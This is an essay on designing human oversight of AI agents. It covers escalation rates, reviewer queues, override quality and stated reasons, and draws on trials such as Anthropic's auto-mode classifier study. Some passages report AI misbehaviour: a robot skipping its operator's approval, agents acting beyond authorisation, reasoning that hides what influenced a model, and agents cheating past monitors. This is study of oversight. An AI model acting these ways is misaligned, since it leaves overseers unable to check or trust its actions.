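*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) extends the model to cases where the agent detects a danger that the human can't see. A warehouse robot proposes a fast grab from a high shelf. Its sensors show that a bracket is failing, but the operator knows only that 30% of such proposals are hazardous. She values a safe grab at +430 on average and a hazardous one at −840, so she expects 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49 and allows the grab. She would also allow it if the robot asked first. The robot predicts this, so it goes ahead without asking and probably brings down the stack.

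If she knew that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, she could infer from the question that she should stop the grab. The team would then lose 100, the penalty for asking, instead of 840. Tong's result is mathematical and assumes that the robot and operator have the same goal, but it suggests one good reason for an agent to ask sparingly. If the invoice agent queries every third payment, the supervisor learns almost nothing from its query about the packaging supplier.

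### How many cases a team can take

Suppose a firm has 50 agents, each taking 20 consequential actions an hour and escalating 10% of them. At three minutes per case, the resulting 100 cases an hour require five hours of review, so six reviewers are busy 83% of the time.

If the agents escalate 2% instead, there are 20 cases an hour, which take one person an hour to review. Six reviewers would be busy 17% of the time, and two could handle the work in half their time. But another 80 actions an hour would go ahead without review. If one in a hundred of them is bad and costs £500, the firm loses £400 an hour on average. The four extra reviewers would cost £160 an hour at £40 each, so in this example the higher escalation rate is worth paying for if reviewers catch most of the bad actions.

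At 10% the six reviewers seem to have some time to spare, but they can't take many more cases. *SARC* uses a standard formula from queueing theory for the average wait:

average wait = P / (cμ − λ),

where P is the probability that a new case has to wait at all, c is the number of reviewers, μ is how many cases each can handle in an hour and λ is how many arrive. Six reviewers can handle 120 cases an hour.

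| Share escalated | Cases an hour | Reviewers busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20 | 17% | Almost none |
| 10% | 100 | 83% | About 2 minutes |
| 11% | 110 | 92% | About 5 minutes |
| 11.5% | 115 | 96% | About 11 minutes |
| 11.9% | 119 | 99% | About 59 minutes |
| 12% | 120 | 100% | Grows without limit |

The wait grows so sharply because cases arrive unevenly and only spare capacity can clear a backlog. When 100 cases arrive an hour, the reviewers can handle 20 more than that, so they clear a backlog of ten in half an hour. When 119 arrive an hour, clearing the same backlog takes ten hours. The formula assumes that cases arrive independently. If all fifty agents prepare their payments at five o'clock, the waits will be longer.

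More careful reviews lengthen waits, just as more cases do. *Queue & AI* (2026) shows this for people who check AI drafts. In the example, if each review took three and a half minutes instead of three, the average wait at 10% would rise from about 2 minutes to about 19. The extra half-minute might catch another forged invoice, but it could also make many honest payments late.

If hiring doesn't keep pace with the number of agents, the share of actions that people review must fall. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), which proposes a fixed cap on reviewers' hours, proves this for steadily growing demand. Six reviewers can take at most 12% of the actions of fifty agents, 6% for a hundred agents and 3% for two hundred. Reviewers also tire, and *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) finds that safety peaks at some rate below escalating everything. The person who sets the triggers therefore needs to know how many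 reviewers are on duty, and should recalculate when someone leaves.

### When nobody answers

The £18,400 payment should be refused if no reviewer answers in time. *SARC* requires the software to apply this default to every escalated action. If unanswered requests were approved instead, actions would go unreviewed when reviewers were busiest, and a fraudster could get an invoice paid by sending it with a few hundred others on a Friday afternoon.

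*SARC* sets the deadline by the action's reversibility window, the time within which someone can undo it without the cost growing. That makes sense for a sent payment that the bank can recall until the evening. A payment on hold doesn't need undoing, so its deadline should depend on when the delay starts to do harm.

Refusal is a poor default when waiting is expected to do more harm than acting. Suppose the agent escalates a £50,000 tax payment at nine in the evening because the amount is large. The firm has used the account for years, there is a 1% chance something is wrong, and missing the midnight deadline costs £1,500. Even if a mistake lost the whole sum, paying would have an expected cost of £500, compared with £1,485 for holding. The firm should let this payment go out if nobody answers.

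While it waits, the agent can sometimes take a smaller step that reduces the harm of waiting without committing the firm to much. An agent that suspects an intruder on a company laptop could disconnect the laptop from the network and leave the files alone until a person has looked. The invoice agent could tell the supplier that the payment will be late, using the contact details in last year's contract.

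If the supervisor is absent, the case should move to somebody else before the default applies. AWS recommends setting time limits after which a case goes to a second reviewer or a safe default applies. For the packaging payment, the supervisor might have until 17:10, his deputy until 17:40 and the finance director until 18:00, when the payment would be held if nobody had decided. Each of them needs a login, the right to release the payment and enough time to read the case. The deputy shouldn't be the clerk who matched the invoice, because she would be reviewing her own work.

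A time limit doesn't help if the complaint is about the supervisor, since he can answer it within seconds. Suppose he changed the supplier's bank details, and the clerk objects. A system that sends every objection to her supervisor would warn him about this one and let him dismiss it. The software should check whether the recipient entered the change, requested the payment or appears in the complaint. If so, it should send the case to the finance director or internal audit without notifying him, and suspend his right to release that payment. In a firm too small to have either, the case could go to the owner or, if the complaint is about the owner, to the outside accountant.

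## Do people with the power to override use it at the right moments?

A supervisor can make the wrong decision even when a case reaches the right person in time. Letting a bad action through, such as a payment to a fraudster, is a miss, and stopping a good one is a false alarm. The supervisor's detection rate, d, is the share of bad actions he stops, and his false-alarm rate, f, is the share of good actions he stops.

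The easiest number to collect is the override rate, the share of all actions that people stop or change. If b is the share of actions that are bad, then

override rate = b × d + (1 − b) × f.

A firm can't work out d or f from the override rate alone. Suppose two supervisors each review 1,000 payments, 10 of which are bad, and each stops 30, an override rate of 3%. The first stops all 10 bad payments and 20 good ones, while the second stops only good ones. Using the earlier example's costs of $20,000 for each bad payment that goes through and $200 for each wrong stop, the first supervisor's errors cost $4,000 and the second's cost $206,000.

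Some regulators nevertheless infer a lot from this number. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) cites European and British guidance that treats a decision as fully automated if the human reviewer agrees with the algorithm too often. The worry about rubber-stamping is reasonable, but if an agent is right 99.9% of the time, a perfect supervisor will agree with it just as often.

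### A planted command and 1,053 reviewers

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains that the company stopped asking many users to approve its programming agent's commands one at a time because users had been approving 97% of the requests. In auto mode, a classifier (a separate model that sorts actions into allowed and blocked) checks the commands instead.

Most of the commands were probably harmless, so an approval rate of 97% doesn't prove carelessness. To find out whether people were reading the prompts, the company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, though approving it had no effect.

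Only 143 of the 1,053 testers (13.6%) refused the command. The classifier blocked it in 937 of the same 1,053 cases (89%). Anthropic also reports how often the testers and the classifier disagreed, which determines the other two cells of the table.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier wrongly allowed, about 5%. If their errors had been independent of the classifier's, they would have caught about 16. The numbers are small, but the gap suggests that the commands the classifier missed were also harder for people to catch.

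The testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, which is a fairly direct measure of approval fatigue. They refused about 17% of those that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. The classifier's rate didn't change.

Anthropic has an interest in these results because it built the classifier, commissioned the study and sells the agent, which can work for longer when nobody has to approve its commands. The testers also had no code of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than real users. Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for the testers, which leaves the comparison incomplete, because a program that blocked every command would have scored 100% on this test.

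Still, the gap is 75 percentage points, and only a very lopsided design could produce all of it. The classifier probably catches more of the clearly dangerous commands than the average person clicking through prompts. This result doesn't show how it compares with a careful engineer working on her own production system, and the company still recommends human review there.

In real use, among sessions that safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode, perhaps according to how risky the work was, and another model graded the harm.

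When the agent presents a whole plan, though, users reject it 39% of the time. Many of those rejections are probably about taste rather than danger, but they show that people will read a proposal and say no when the question seems worth their time. People who face constant small questions often find a way to avoid them. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks.

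### Why most refusals concern harmless actions

Because dangerous actions are rare, most of a reviewer's refusals can be of harmless actions, even if she refuses only a small share of the harmless actions she sees. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, ten of them dangerous. A reviewer who detects 13.6% of dangerous actions catches 1.4 on average. If we assume that she also refuses 3% of the harmless actions, she refuses about 300 of those, so only about one in 220 of her refusals is of a dangerous action.

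| Reviewer | Dangerous actions caught | Harmless actions refused | Refusals per dangerous action caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person, 13.6% detection, 3% false alarms | 1.4 | 300 | About 220 |
| Tired person, 5% detection, 3% false alarms | 0.5 | 300 | About 600 |
| Perfect detection, 3% false alarms | 10 | 300 | About 31 |
| Classifier, 89% detection, 0.4% false alarms | 8.9 | 40 | About 5.5 |

Even if a supervisor never missed a dangerous action, 30 of every 31 actions she refused would be harmless. She would learn that her refusals are nearly always unnecessary, which would probably make her less attentive. If her manager scored her on the share of correct decisions, she would get about 97%, while a colleague who approved everything without reading it would get 99.9%.

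The 3% is an assumption, loosely based on how often users say no. Refusing a harmless command isn't always a mistake, since the user may want the agent to do something else. The classifier's 0.4% comes from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier account of testing it on 10,000 real actions by employees' agents, so the last row combines results from two different tests.

In that earlier account, reducing the classifier's false alarms also increased its misses. Its first stage, a quick filter that leans towards blocking, flagged 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of overeager ones, meaning actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. A slower second stage reconsiders whatever the filter flags. With both stages, false alarms fell to 0.4% but misses rose to 17%.

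In the example of 10,000 actions, the second stage would prevent about 809 false alarms and let roughly one more dangerous action through. If a dangerous action costs $20,000, adding the second stage is worthwhile whenever a false alarm costs more than about $26. The miss rates are rough estimates because Anthropic had only 52 real overeager actions to test on.

### Green's case against relying on human oversight

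Results like the testers' support an argument Green made before AI agents were common. He surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents, court cases and manuals about human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful" without defining the word precisely.

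He argues first that people can't do what these policies ask of them. Automation bias makes them accept wrong advice and overlook problems the machine doesn't flag. Police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system correct three times as often as they were. Judges in several US jurisdictions made the opposite mistake, often detaining defendants despite advice to release them. Explanations of the algorithm's advice sometimes made people trust it more when it was wrong. Training reduced automation bias but didn't eliminate it.

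One reason to expect this is that an agency usually adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff do, and then asks the same staff to spot the algorithm's bad predictions, which can be harder than making their own predictions.

Green's second argument is that requiring human oversight makes a flawed system look safe enough to use and shifts the blame to the people at the bottom. When police in Detroit arrested a man because of an incorrect face match, the vendors and the police chief blamed the investigators, even though the chief had himself admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detective and his commanding officer had not made the decision to buy it.

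He finds the same evasion in a Wisconsin court ruling on COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will be arrested again. The state's supreme court let judges consult it at sentencing because they could disregard it, and upheld one man's sentence because it would have been the same without the score. But judges have no reason to look at the score unless it is allowed to change sentences, and in that case the court's doubts about its accuracy still apply.

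His alternative is "institutional oversight". Before using an algorithm for a high-stakes decision, an agency would have to show in writing that the algorithm is suitable and provide experimental evidence that the proposed human oversight works. It would test the oversight on laypeople first, then on practitioners, and monitor overrides after launch. The public or an elected body would have to approve the agency's report, as the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, must approve surveillance technology. Some uses would be prohibited no matter how good the oversight was.

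This puts the burden of proof in the right place, but the claim that people "cannot" oversee algorithms is harder to defend, because how well they do it depends so much on what they know. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) points out that laboratory comparisons of people and risk scores usually give both the same facts. Participants in such studies have no situational knowledge to contribute. Green himself mentions the Allegheny study as an exception, and the call workers there could check the records.

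### A trial in child protection

Grimon and Mills (2026), in *Better Together?*, ran a randomised trial of a similar tool in a large Colorado county. Every weekday, teams of about five social workers decided which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. For about half of the households, chosen at random, the team could also see a score from 1 to 20 that predicted each child's risk of removal to foster care within two years. The team heard the new allegation first, then usually looked up the score, and could ignore it.

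The trial covered 4,681 children. Those whose teams had access to the score later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. An index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment fell by a modest 0.05 standard deviations, a result that was barely statistically significant (p = 0.046).

Child welfare teams investigated about 30% of reports whether or not they had the algorithm's score, and having it didn't make them more likely to investigate children with high scores. They seem to have used other grounds to make better choices about which reports to investigate. Investigators found an injury on about 11% of the children they visited when the team had the score, compared with 6% when it didn't. The algorithm couldn't read the new allegation, but Grimon and Mills suggest that its score saved the teams the effort of piecing together a family's history, so they could think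 about what had changed.

#### Would a default rule have done better?

An agency could require an investigation whenever a score is high enough. To see whether this would help, Grimon and Mills looked at children who had the highest score, 20, but whom the teams had decided not to investigate. When the teams had no access to the score, these children's later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above the average. A default rule to investigate might well have protected some of them.

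When the teams could see the score, the children who scored 20 but whom the teams left alone later suffered harm only 0.1 standard deviations above the average. The teams had already found most of the children the rule would have caught, so the rule would mainly have added visits to families who didn't need them. The reduction in harm is only weakly significant (p = 0.07), so this is little more than a reason to doubt the value of a default rule in that county.

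The law didn't allow a trial arm in which the algorithm decided alone, so the comparison with full automation is a simulation. Its assumptions favoured the algorithm. The teams still did slightly better under realistic estimates of how much an investigation helps, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The study is also part of a research programme led by two people who helped develop the Allegheny tool, one of whom also helped develop the tool in this study.

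This trial is partly a counterexample to Green's argument, because it shows professionals using an algorithm well in a high-stakes setting. It is partly the sort of evidence he asked for, because somebody measured how well they used it, which he says agencies fail to do. The teams also had advantages that the invoice supervisor lacks. They discussed every case for several minutes, and no action went ahead by default if they failed to object.

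### Judges who override often, and not always well

Judges show little sign of rubber-stamping algorithmic recommendations. In the first randomised field trial of a risk score for pretrial decisions, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review, decisions followed the recommendation about 70% of the time when the score was available. Error rates did not differ significantly between cases with and without the score. This is weak evidence about judges in general, because the analysis that Grimon and Mills cite covers only one judge. In Virginia, the influence of a sentencing tool declined over the years, the opposite of what one would expect if judges had grown dependent on it.

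People can override often and still override badly. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study of 62 judges in which Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that some judges did better than the algorithm when they departed from its advice, while others did worse. Both groups had information that the algorithm lacked, but only the better judges knew which parts of it mattered. They were less likely to release defendants whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or a violent charge against an adult. The worse judges tended to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is a poor predictor of misconduct before trial.

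If finance supervisors vary as much as these judges, a firm should look at how well each supervisor uses overrides, as well as whether overrides help on average. It may do better to let one supervisor overrule the agent freely and require another to get a second opinion first.

### Overrides as a limited budget

People may also hold back an override they believe is right because they expect to need it later. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) models a caseworker who has a fixed number of overrides to use over a fixed number of periods. In each period she learns how much good an override would do, then either uses one or saves it. Her best policy is to override only when the gain is at least as large as the value of saving that override for later periods.

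Suppose the finance supervisor thinks he can hold one more payment this week before the director complains, and two more doubtful cases are coming. A hold gains nothing in half of such cases and an average of £1,000 in the other half. Saving the hold for the second case is therefore worth £500 on average, so he should use it on the first only if the gain there is at least £500.

If every gain were ten times as large, his threshold would rise to £5,000 and he would hold payments exactly as often as before. Pokharel and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of distributions, the best override rate depends on the shape of the distribution and not on the size of the gains. He should wait if a few cases matter far more than the rest, and use his overrides earlier if the gains are all similar. So even a perfect decision-maker's override rate doesn't measure how much good the overrides do.

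In records from homelessness services in St. Louis, overrides shifted towards a type of housing when places of that type had recently opened up. They also peaked on Mondays and early in the financial year, though staffing and the timing of new cases could explain this calendar pattern. The researchers had to infer the standard rule from past decisions, so an "override" here means a departure from the usual choice and may not be a rejection of a computer's recommendation. A firm could easily check for a similar calendar pattern by comparing how often its supervisors hold the same kind of payment on Mondays and on Fridays.

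### Can AI supervisors help?

An AI supervisor can intervene at the wrong time even though it doesn't get tired after 50 prompts. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tested five AI supervisors in a simulated back office where other agents issued refunds, handled product recalls and recorded damaged stock. Before each irreversible action, the supervisor could allow the action or replace it with another. The supervisor could intervene only once per run and didn't know whether the run would fail.

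Canale and Soulis then restored the simulation to the moment of the intervention. They let the working agent continue five times from the supervisor's replacement action and five times from its original action. The difference between the two success rates is the effect of the intervention. The net score in the table averages this effect over all 87 runs and subtracts five percentage points for each interruption.

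| AI supervisor | Gain in success on 62 failing runs | False alarms on 25 good runs | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 45.5 points | 2 | 29.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.5 points | 3 | 27.5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 35.5 points | 1 | 21.7 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 32.9 points | 8 | 19.7 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 30.6 points | 3 | 18.1 |

All five helped, and their false alarms did almost no damage because the working agent usually finished the task anyway. But 71% of the runs were heading for failure, a rate no firm would tolerate. Suppose instead that 100 of 10,000 runs were heading for failure. At the rates in the test, Gemini 3.8 Flash would interrupt about 95 of them and 792 of the good ones. It would rescue the equivalent of about 45 runs, but the penalty for all the interruptions would equal about 44 runs. This estimate rests on only two false alarms in 25 runs, but the benefit clearly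 depends on how often the agent fails.

GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best at diagnosing failed runs afterwards, when its corrections raised the success rate by 45.2 points. But it was the worst at intervening live, and it tended to step in too early. In 40% of the failing runs, it intervened before the step that it later named as decisive. It usually just made the working agent read another document, after which the agent could repeat its mistake. A firm therefore shouldn't choose an AI supervisor because it writes good incident reports. It would be worth checking whether the same is true of people.

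#### Dividing the work between a person and a classifier

Anthropic found that in most of the classifier's misses it examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as something the user had agreed to. A user who asks an agent to "clean up" a code change, for example, may not have agreed to let it overwrite the shared history. The user knows what she meant, so she is a good person to ask. An automated check could review every action and send a person only the few whose authorisation is in doubt.

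The firm should be careful about who can release commands that the classifier blocks. If the testers had held that right and behaved as they did in the experiment, they would have released 800 of the 937 dangerous commands it caught. They would probably have examined a rare warning more closely than a routine prompt, but that assumption needs testing.

### How to measure the quality of overrides

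A firm can measure its supervisors' detection rate by planting errors, as Anthropic did. It can use the fake invoice that tests an agent's summary to test the supervisor too, by adding it to the payment queue with no way to move money and recording whether the supervisor holds it. It should also plant some genuine payments that look odd, because otherwise a supervisor who stops everything will get a perfect score. Some of the tests should come late in the day.

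Planting errors is a much quicker way to measure how often a supervisor catches them than waiting for real ones. If one payment in 1,000 is bad, a firm would have to process 50,000 payments to see fifty bad ones, and it might never discover some of those. Fifty planted errors still give only a rough estimate. If the supervisor catches seven, the true detection rate is probably between 7% and 26%. The firm also has to space the planted errors out, because a supervisor who sees a fake invoice every morning will soon start looking for it.

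A firm can test whether a supervisor notices errors, and it can use a drill to test how he responds once he knows about one. In a realistic copy of the system, someone tells him that the agent is paying the wrong accounts. The firm then measures how long he takes to find and hold the affected payments, and how many would have gone out in the meantime. It can run both tests before the agent handles real money, which is roughly what Green wants public agencies to do.

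Neither method shows whether the overrides in daily work were right. To find out, the firm has to follow up real cases, but it may be unable to see what would have happened without the override. A judge who jails a defendant never learns whether the defendant would have committed a crime if released. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call this the selective label problem. Comparing jailed defendants with released ones who have similar records doesn't solve it, because the judge may have jailed the first group for a good reason that isn't in the records.

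When courts assign cases to strict and lenient judges at random, researchers can see what happens to the defendants whom only the lenient judges release. In Grimon and Mills's trial, random assignment meant that both groups of children faced the same risk at the start. The children left alone in one group came to less harm than those left alone in the other, so the teams in that group must have sent their investigators to the riskier children. A firm could likewise assign doubtful payments to supervisors at random and compare the losses on the payments each one releases.

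An override also shouldn't get credit for a recovery that would have happened anyway. When Canale and Soulis restored failed runs at a random step and repeated the agent's own action, the agent went on to succeed 27.7% of the time. A firm can repeat this comparison for software agents that work in a copy of its systems. It can't rerun a case that depends on a supplier, but a few days after each hold, someone other than the supervisor could phone the supplier to find out whether the account was genuine.

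Checking only the payments the supervisor held would reveal his false alarms but none of his misses, so the firm also has to check some he approved. If about nine of the 9,700 payments he approved are bad, a random sample of 200 has only about a one-in-six chance of including any of them. Most of the checks should therefore go to large payments and new accounts, with a small random sample to catch kinds of fraud nobody thought to look for.

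## Should an override need a stated reason?

A supervisor who stops the £18,400 payment should usually have to write down why, though not before an emergency stop. When a lot is at stake, people who agree with the agent should have to give reasons too, because otherwise agreeing is the quickest way to clear the queue.

A stated rationale is the recorded reason for a decision. This one payment can produce three of them.

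| Whose reason | What it might be | Who needs it most |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's, for preparing the payment | The invoice matches the purchase order, and a letter gives the new account | The clerk, who has to approve or reject it |
| The clerk's, for approving it | She rang the number in last year's contract, and someone confirmed the change | The supervisor, who didn't hear the call |
| The supervisor's, for overruling her | Three other suppliers moved to the same bank this week | The clerk, who can't see their accounts, and whoever decides on the release |

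Writing a reason for an override may make the supervisor think before deciding, and reading it may tell the next person something they couldn't see. Months later, a finance director can use it to judge whether the decision was sensible, and the agent's developer can use it to find out what needs fixing. Even if nobody reads the reason, writing it might still improve the supervisor's decision.

### Students who had to explain themselves

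Some of the best evidence that giving reasons improves decisions comes from a data science course at an American university. In *Think Before You Accept*, Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) had students write a short research proposal, then used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, to suggest eight revisions to each one, four sound and four deliberately flawed. One flawed suggestion cited an invented theory with fictitious references, another recommended an irrelevant data source, and the others misinterpreted possible results or proposed an unsuitable structure.

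The main comparison covered 129 students. All had to accept or reject each suggestion separately, and a randomly chosen half also had to write a brief reason each time.

| | No reason required | Reason required |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed suggestions accepted | 65% | 41% |
| Sound suggestions accepted | 81% | 86% |
| Students who accepted all eight | 31% | 16% |
| Median time, students who rejected at least one | 2.0 minutes | 4.9 minutes |

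Students who had to give reasons accepted fewer flawed suggestions of all four kinds. They also accepted slightly more sound suggestions. That increase could easily be chance, but the students didn't just become more suspicious of everything.

A third group could accept the whole list at once, and 32% did. Almost as many students accepted everything when they had to click eight times, so an extra "are you sure?" button probably wouldn't help much. Tao and colleagues can't tell whether the benefit came from the reasons themselves, the time it took to write them, or the hint that some suggestions deserved doubt.

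Many of the reasons were superficial. Students accepted flawed suggestions with remarks such as "worth adding", and some wrote "Not really necessary" beside every flawed suggestion. Of the students who rejected the invented theory, only 14 mentioned that it might be false. Another 18 objected only that it contradicted their hypothesis or was irrelevant to it, so they would presumably have accepted an invented theory that supported their argument.

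A supervisor with a list of polished proposals and an easy way to accept them is in a similar position to the students. But half of the suggestions the students received were flawed, while perhaps one in a hundred of the payments he reviews is. The students also made only eight decisions, in an ungraded exercise, while he makes hundreds a week and is accountable for the money. He may take each reason more seriously than they did, or he may soon tire of writing them.

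The supervisor also knows less about the supplier than the students knew about their own proposals. Tao and colleagues suspect that writing down reasons mostly helps people who already know the subject. If the supervisor doesn't know that the supplier has only two employees, he won't learn this by writing a longer note.

Among students who rejected at least one suggestion, giving reasons added about 22 seconds per decision, or roughly six hours for the 1,000 payment batches in the earlier example. At $50 an hour, that time costs about $300, far less than the $20,000 cost of a single bad batch. The main difficulty is that hardly anyone will write 1,000 thoughtful reasons.

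### What clinicians write

Hospitals have asked doctors for override reasons on a much larger scale. Prescribing software warns a doctor who orders, for example, two drugs that interact badly, and the doctor can override the warning. Unlike a supervisor's stop, this kind of override lets an action go ahead. It is also routine. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports that doctors at one hospital overrode 92% of 7,098 alerts.

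Many of the reasons recorded for overrides are uninformative. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* covers about 4.2 million overrides at two Saudi hospitals. Users selected no reason for 38% of them. For another 43% they chose "physician approved override", which records only that somebody approved the override. They typed an explanation for fewer than one in 200, and about two thirds of those entries were nonsense such as "CCCC". Roughly one override in a thousand had a meaningful explanation in the user's own words.

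Other reasons sound better but are hard to assess. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review of 23 studies, lists "will monitor as recommended" among the most common reasons for overriding a drug interaction warning. That may well be true, but in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, a study of primary care, reviewers judged 158 of 496 overrides inappropriate even though nearly all of them came with a reason from the menu. "Will monitor" is a promise, so a hospital could check whether anyone ordered the blood test. A finance office could likewise check whether anyone who entered "will phone the supplier" made the call.

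A menu can also hide disagreement. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* describes an alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Doctors overrode it 742 times. They could choose to repeat the measurement, review the chart, talk to the patient, order a different dose or select "other", but no option let them say the advice was wrong. In the 98 comments they typed, some doctors disagreed with the advice, and some said their patients couldn't tolerate the drug.

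Typed explanations often point to another person. Saudi users wrote things like "allowed by doctor", six of the 18 explanations in the primary care study cited another clinician's recommendation, and some doctors who overrode the blood pressure alert left the matter to a colleague. An investigator can use such explanations to find out whom to ask next. They also suggest that the person typing didn't regard the decision as their own, which is probably also true of a clerk who writes "supervisor said so".

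These figures don't compare clinicians who had to give a reason with clinicians who didn't, so they can't show whether the requirement made anyone think harder. They do show that a reader may learn little from millions of recorded reasons. A full log can also make a weak system look well supervised, which is close to Green's broader criticism of human oversight.

### Asking only those who disagree

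The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend enforcement steps against particular migrants. A caseworker accepts or rejects each recommendation. The campaign group Privacy International (2025) obtained redacted training manuals and reports that caseworkers have to explain a rejection but not an acceptance. The group's summary of its complaint, *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government* (2025), adds that caseworkers have longer to revise a rejection than an acceptance, and calls these features "design nudges".

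The Home Office disputes that the tool makes the decisions. It told the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, that staff may reject any recommendation and have no targets for accepting or rejecting them. It also says that accepting a recommendation doesn't carry out the action, because staff must still enter it in another system. In a statement published by Privacy International, lawyers for some of the migrants say officials sometimes accept recommendations without giving reasons, which the manuals allow. According to Computer Weekly's *ICO investigates lawfulness of algorithms used in immigration enforcement*, the regulator was looking into the complaint in August 2025. To measure how much the one-sided rule changes decisions, someone would have to compare acceptance rates with and without it.

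Suppose a finance office requires its clerks to write a reason whenever they reject a payment proposed by an AI agent. At half past five, a clerk has fifty payments left and isn't sure about one of them. Approving it takes a second, while rejecting it takes a minute of writing, and her supervisor may read the note and disagree. She will still write the note if she is certain of fraud, but if she has only a slight doubt, the extra minute may well lead her to approve the payment.

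The firm would also collect no reasons for the operator's failures to override. In the example of 1,000 batches, the operator working alone would write about 56 reasons, but none would be about the four bad batches she let through.

People often explain their disagreement without being told to. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* describes a hospital pilot in which users could rate a language model's answers and add a comment. They commented on 13 of their 22 negative ratings and five of their 25 positive ones. The sample is small, but if the pattern is general, a firm that wants to know why people agree will have to ask them.

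The students in Tao's experiment had to give reasons for accepting suggestions as well as for rejecting them, so their results don't support a rule like the Home Office's. If they had needed to give reasons only for rejecting, they might have accepted more of the flawed suggestions.

A firm can still reasonably require a reason only before a release, because a wrong release usually does more harm than a wrong hold. This rule applies whether or not the person agrees with the agent. By the same logic, Home Office caseworkers should explain why they accept a step towards somebody's detention or removal.

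The two considerations can also conflict. Allegheny County required a supervisor's approval to screen out the highest-risk cases. This protected children from a missed investigation, but it also made disagreeing with the tool harder than agreeing with it.

### When the reason comes from the agent

An agent can easily give a fluent reason for every action, and people may find it persuasive even when the action is wrong. Some of Tao's students accepted the unsuitable structure and justified this by repeating the AI's claim that it would make the proposal more readable. A clerk could likewise copy the agent's reason for paying the packaging supplier. Her supervisor would then see two reasons for the payment, although the clerk had only repeated the agent's.

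The agent's explanation may also leave out what caused the action. Anthropic researchers tested this in 2025 by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. When a model switched to the answer that the hint pointed to, the hint had evidently influenced it, but the model's written reasoning usually didn't mention the hint. Newer models may do better, but a supervisor reading one explanation still can't tell whether it is complete.

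Written reasoning is still worth keeping. OpenAI researchers reported in the same year that a second model caught more of an agent's cheating when it could read the agent's reasoning as well as see its actions. A supervisor can use the reasoning to find mistakes but shouldn't treat a sensible explanation as proof that the payment is safe.

The Home Office says that IPIC applies fixed rules and involves no machine learning, so in principle it could report exactly which rule a person's record had met. An invoice agent built on a language model can't report the reasons for its actions as reliably.

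The firm can, however, have ordinary software log the documents the agent opened, the account number in each, and the checks it ran or skipped. If the agent's reason is "supplier's letter confirms the new account", the log might show that the letter arrived in the same email as the invoice. For large payments, the clerk could also write her own reason before she sees the agent's. This should make copying harder, though the firm would have to test whether it improves her decisions.

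### A weak reason and a useful one

Suppose the clerk has approved the £18,400 payment and the supervisor stops it. He might write:

"Possible fraud. Held as a precaution."

He could attach this to any payment in the queue, and the clerk can't tell what she missed. A more useful reason would be:

"Three other suppliers moved to accounts at this bank this week. The clerk rang the number in last year's contract, but the man who answered couldn't name the last order. Nobody has checked who owns the account. Release the payment if the bank confirms that the account belongs to the supplier."

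The stated reason takes about a minute to write. The clerk learns from it about the other suppliers and can correct the supervisor if he has misunderstood her call. If the supervisor goes home, his deputy knows what would justify releasing the money. The finance director can check each statement later, and the developer might decide that the agent should compare new accounts across suppliers.

A useful reason doesn't have to be long. "The bank says this account belongs to someone else" would be enough on its own.

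### When to ask, and for how much

A randomised experiment supports asking for reasons for both approval and rejection, but a firm can't sensibly do this for every payment. It should require reasons only where a mistake would be expensive, such as for large payments to new accounts. If 20 payments in 1,000 qualify, giving reasons would take the supervisor about seven minutes in total at the students' pace, or twenty minutes at a minute each.

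For ordinary payments, a short menu is quicker, and the firm can count the answers. The options should describe things that could be wrong, such as an unconfirmed account, a duplicate invoice, a document the agent misread or a rule that doesn't suit this supplier. "Supervisor approved" shouldn't be one of them. The menu also needs a text box for whatever it leaves out, though people may not use it. Clinicians in the primary care study chose "other" 98 times but typed an explanation only 18 times. Making the box compulsory could produce more entries like "CCCC", so somebody has to read and reply to a few.

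#### Using reasons to fix the system

Simple counts of alerts and overrides can reveal a bad rule. In *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*, doctors at a large teaching hospital overrode 88% of 38,409 very severe alerts. One combination of two blood thinners accounted for half of all the alerts. According to the study, false alarms occurred because rules checked for interactions over too long a period and didn't account for facts about the individual patient. Adjusting the rule for this combination could spare a hospital's doctors many interruptions.

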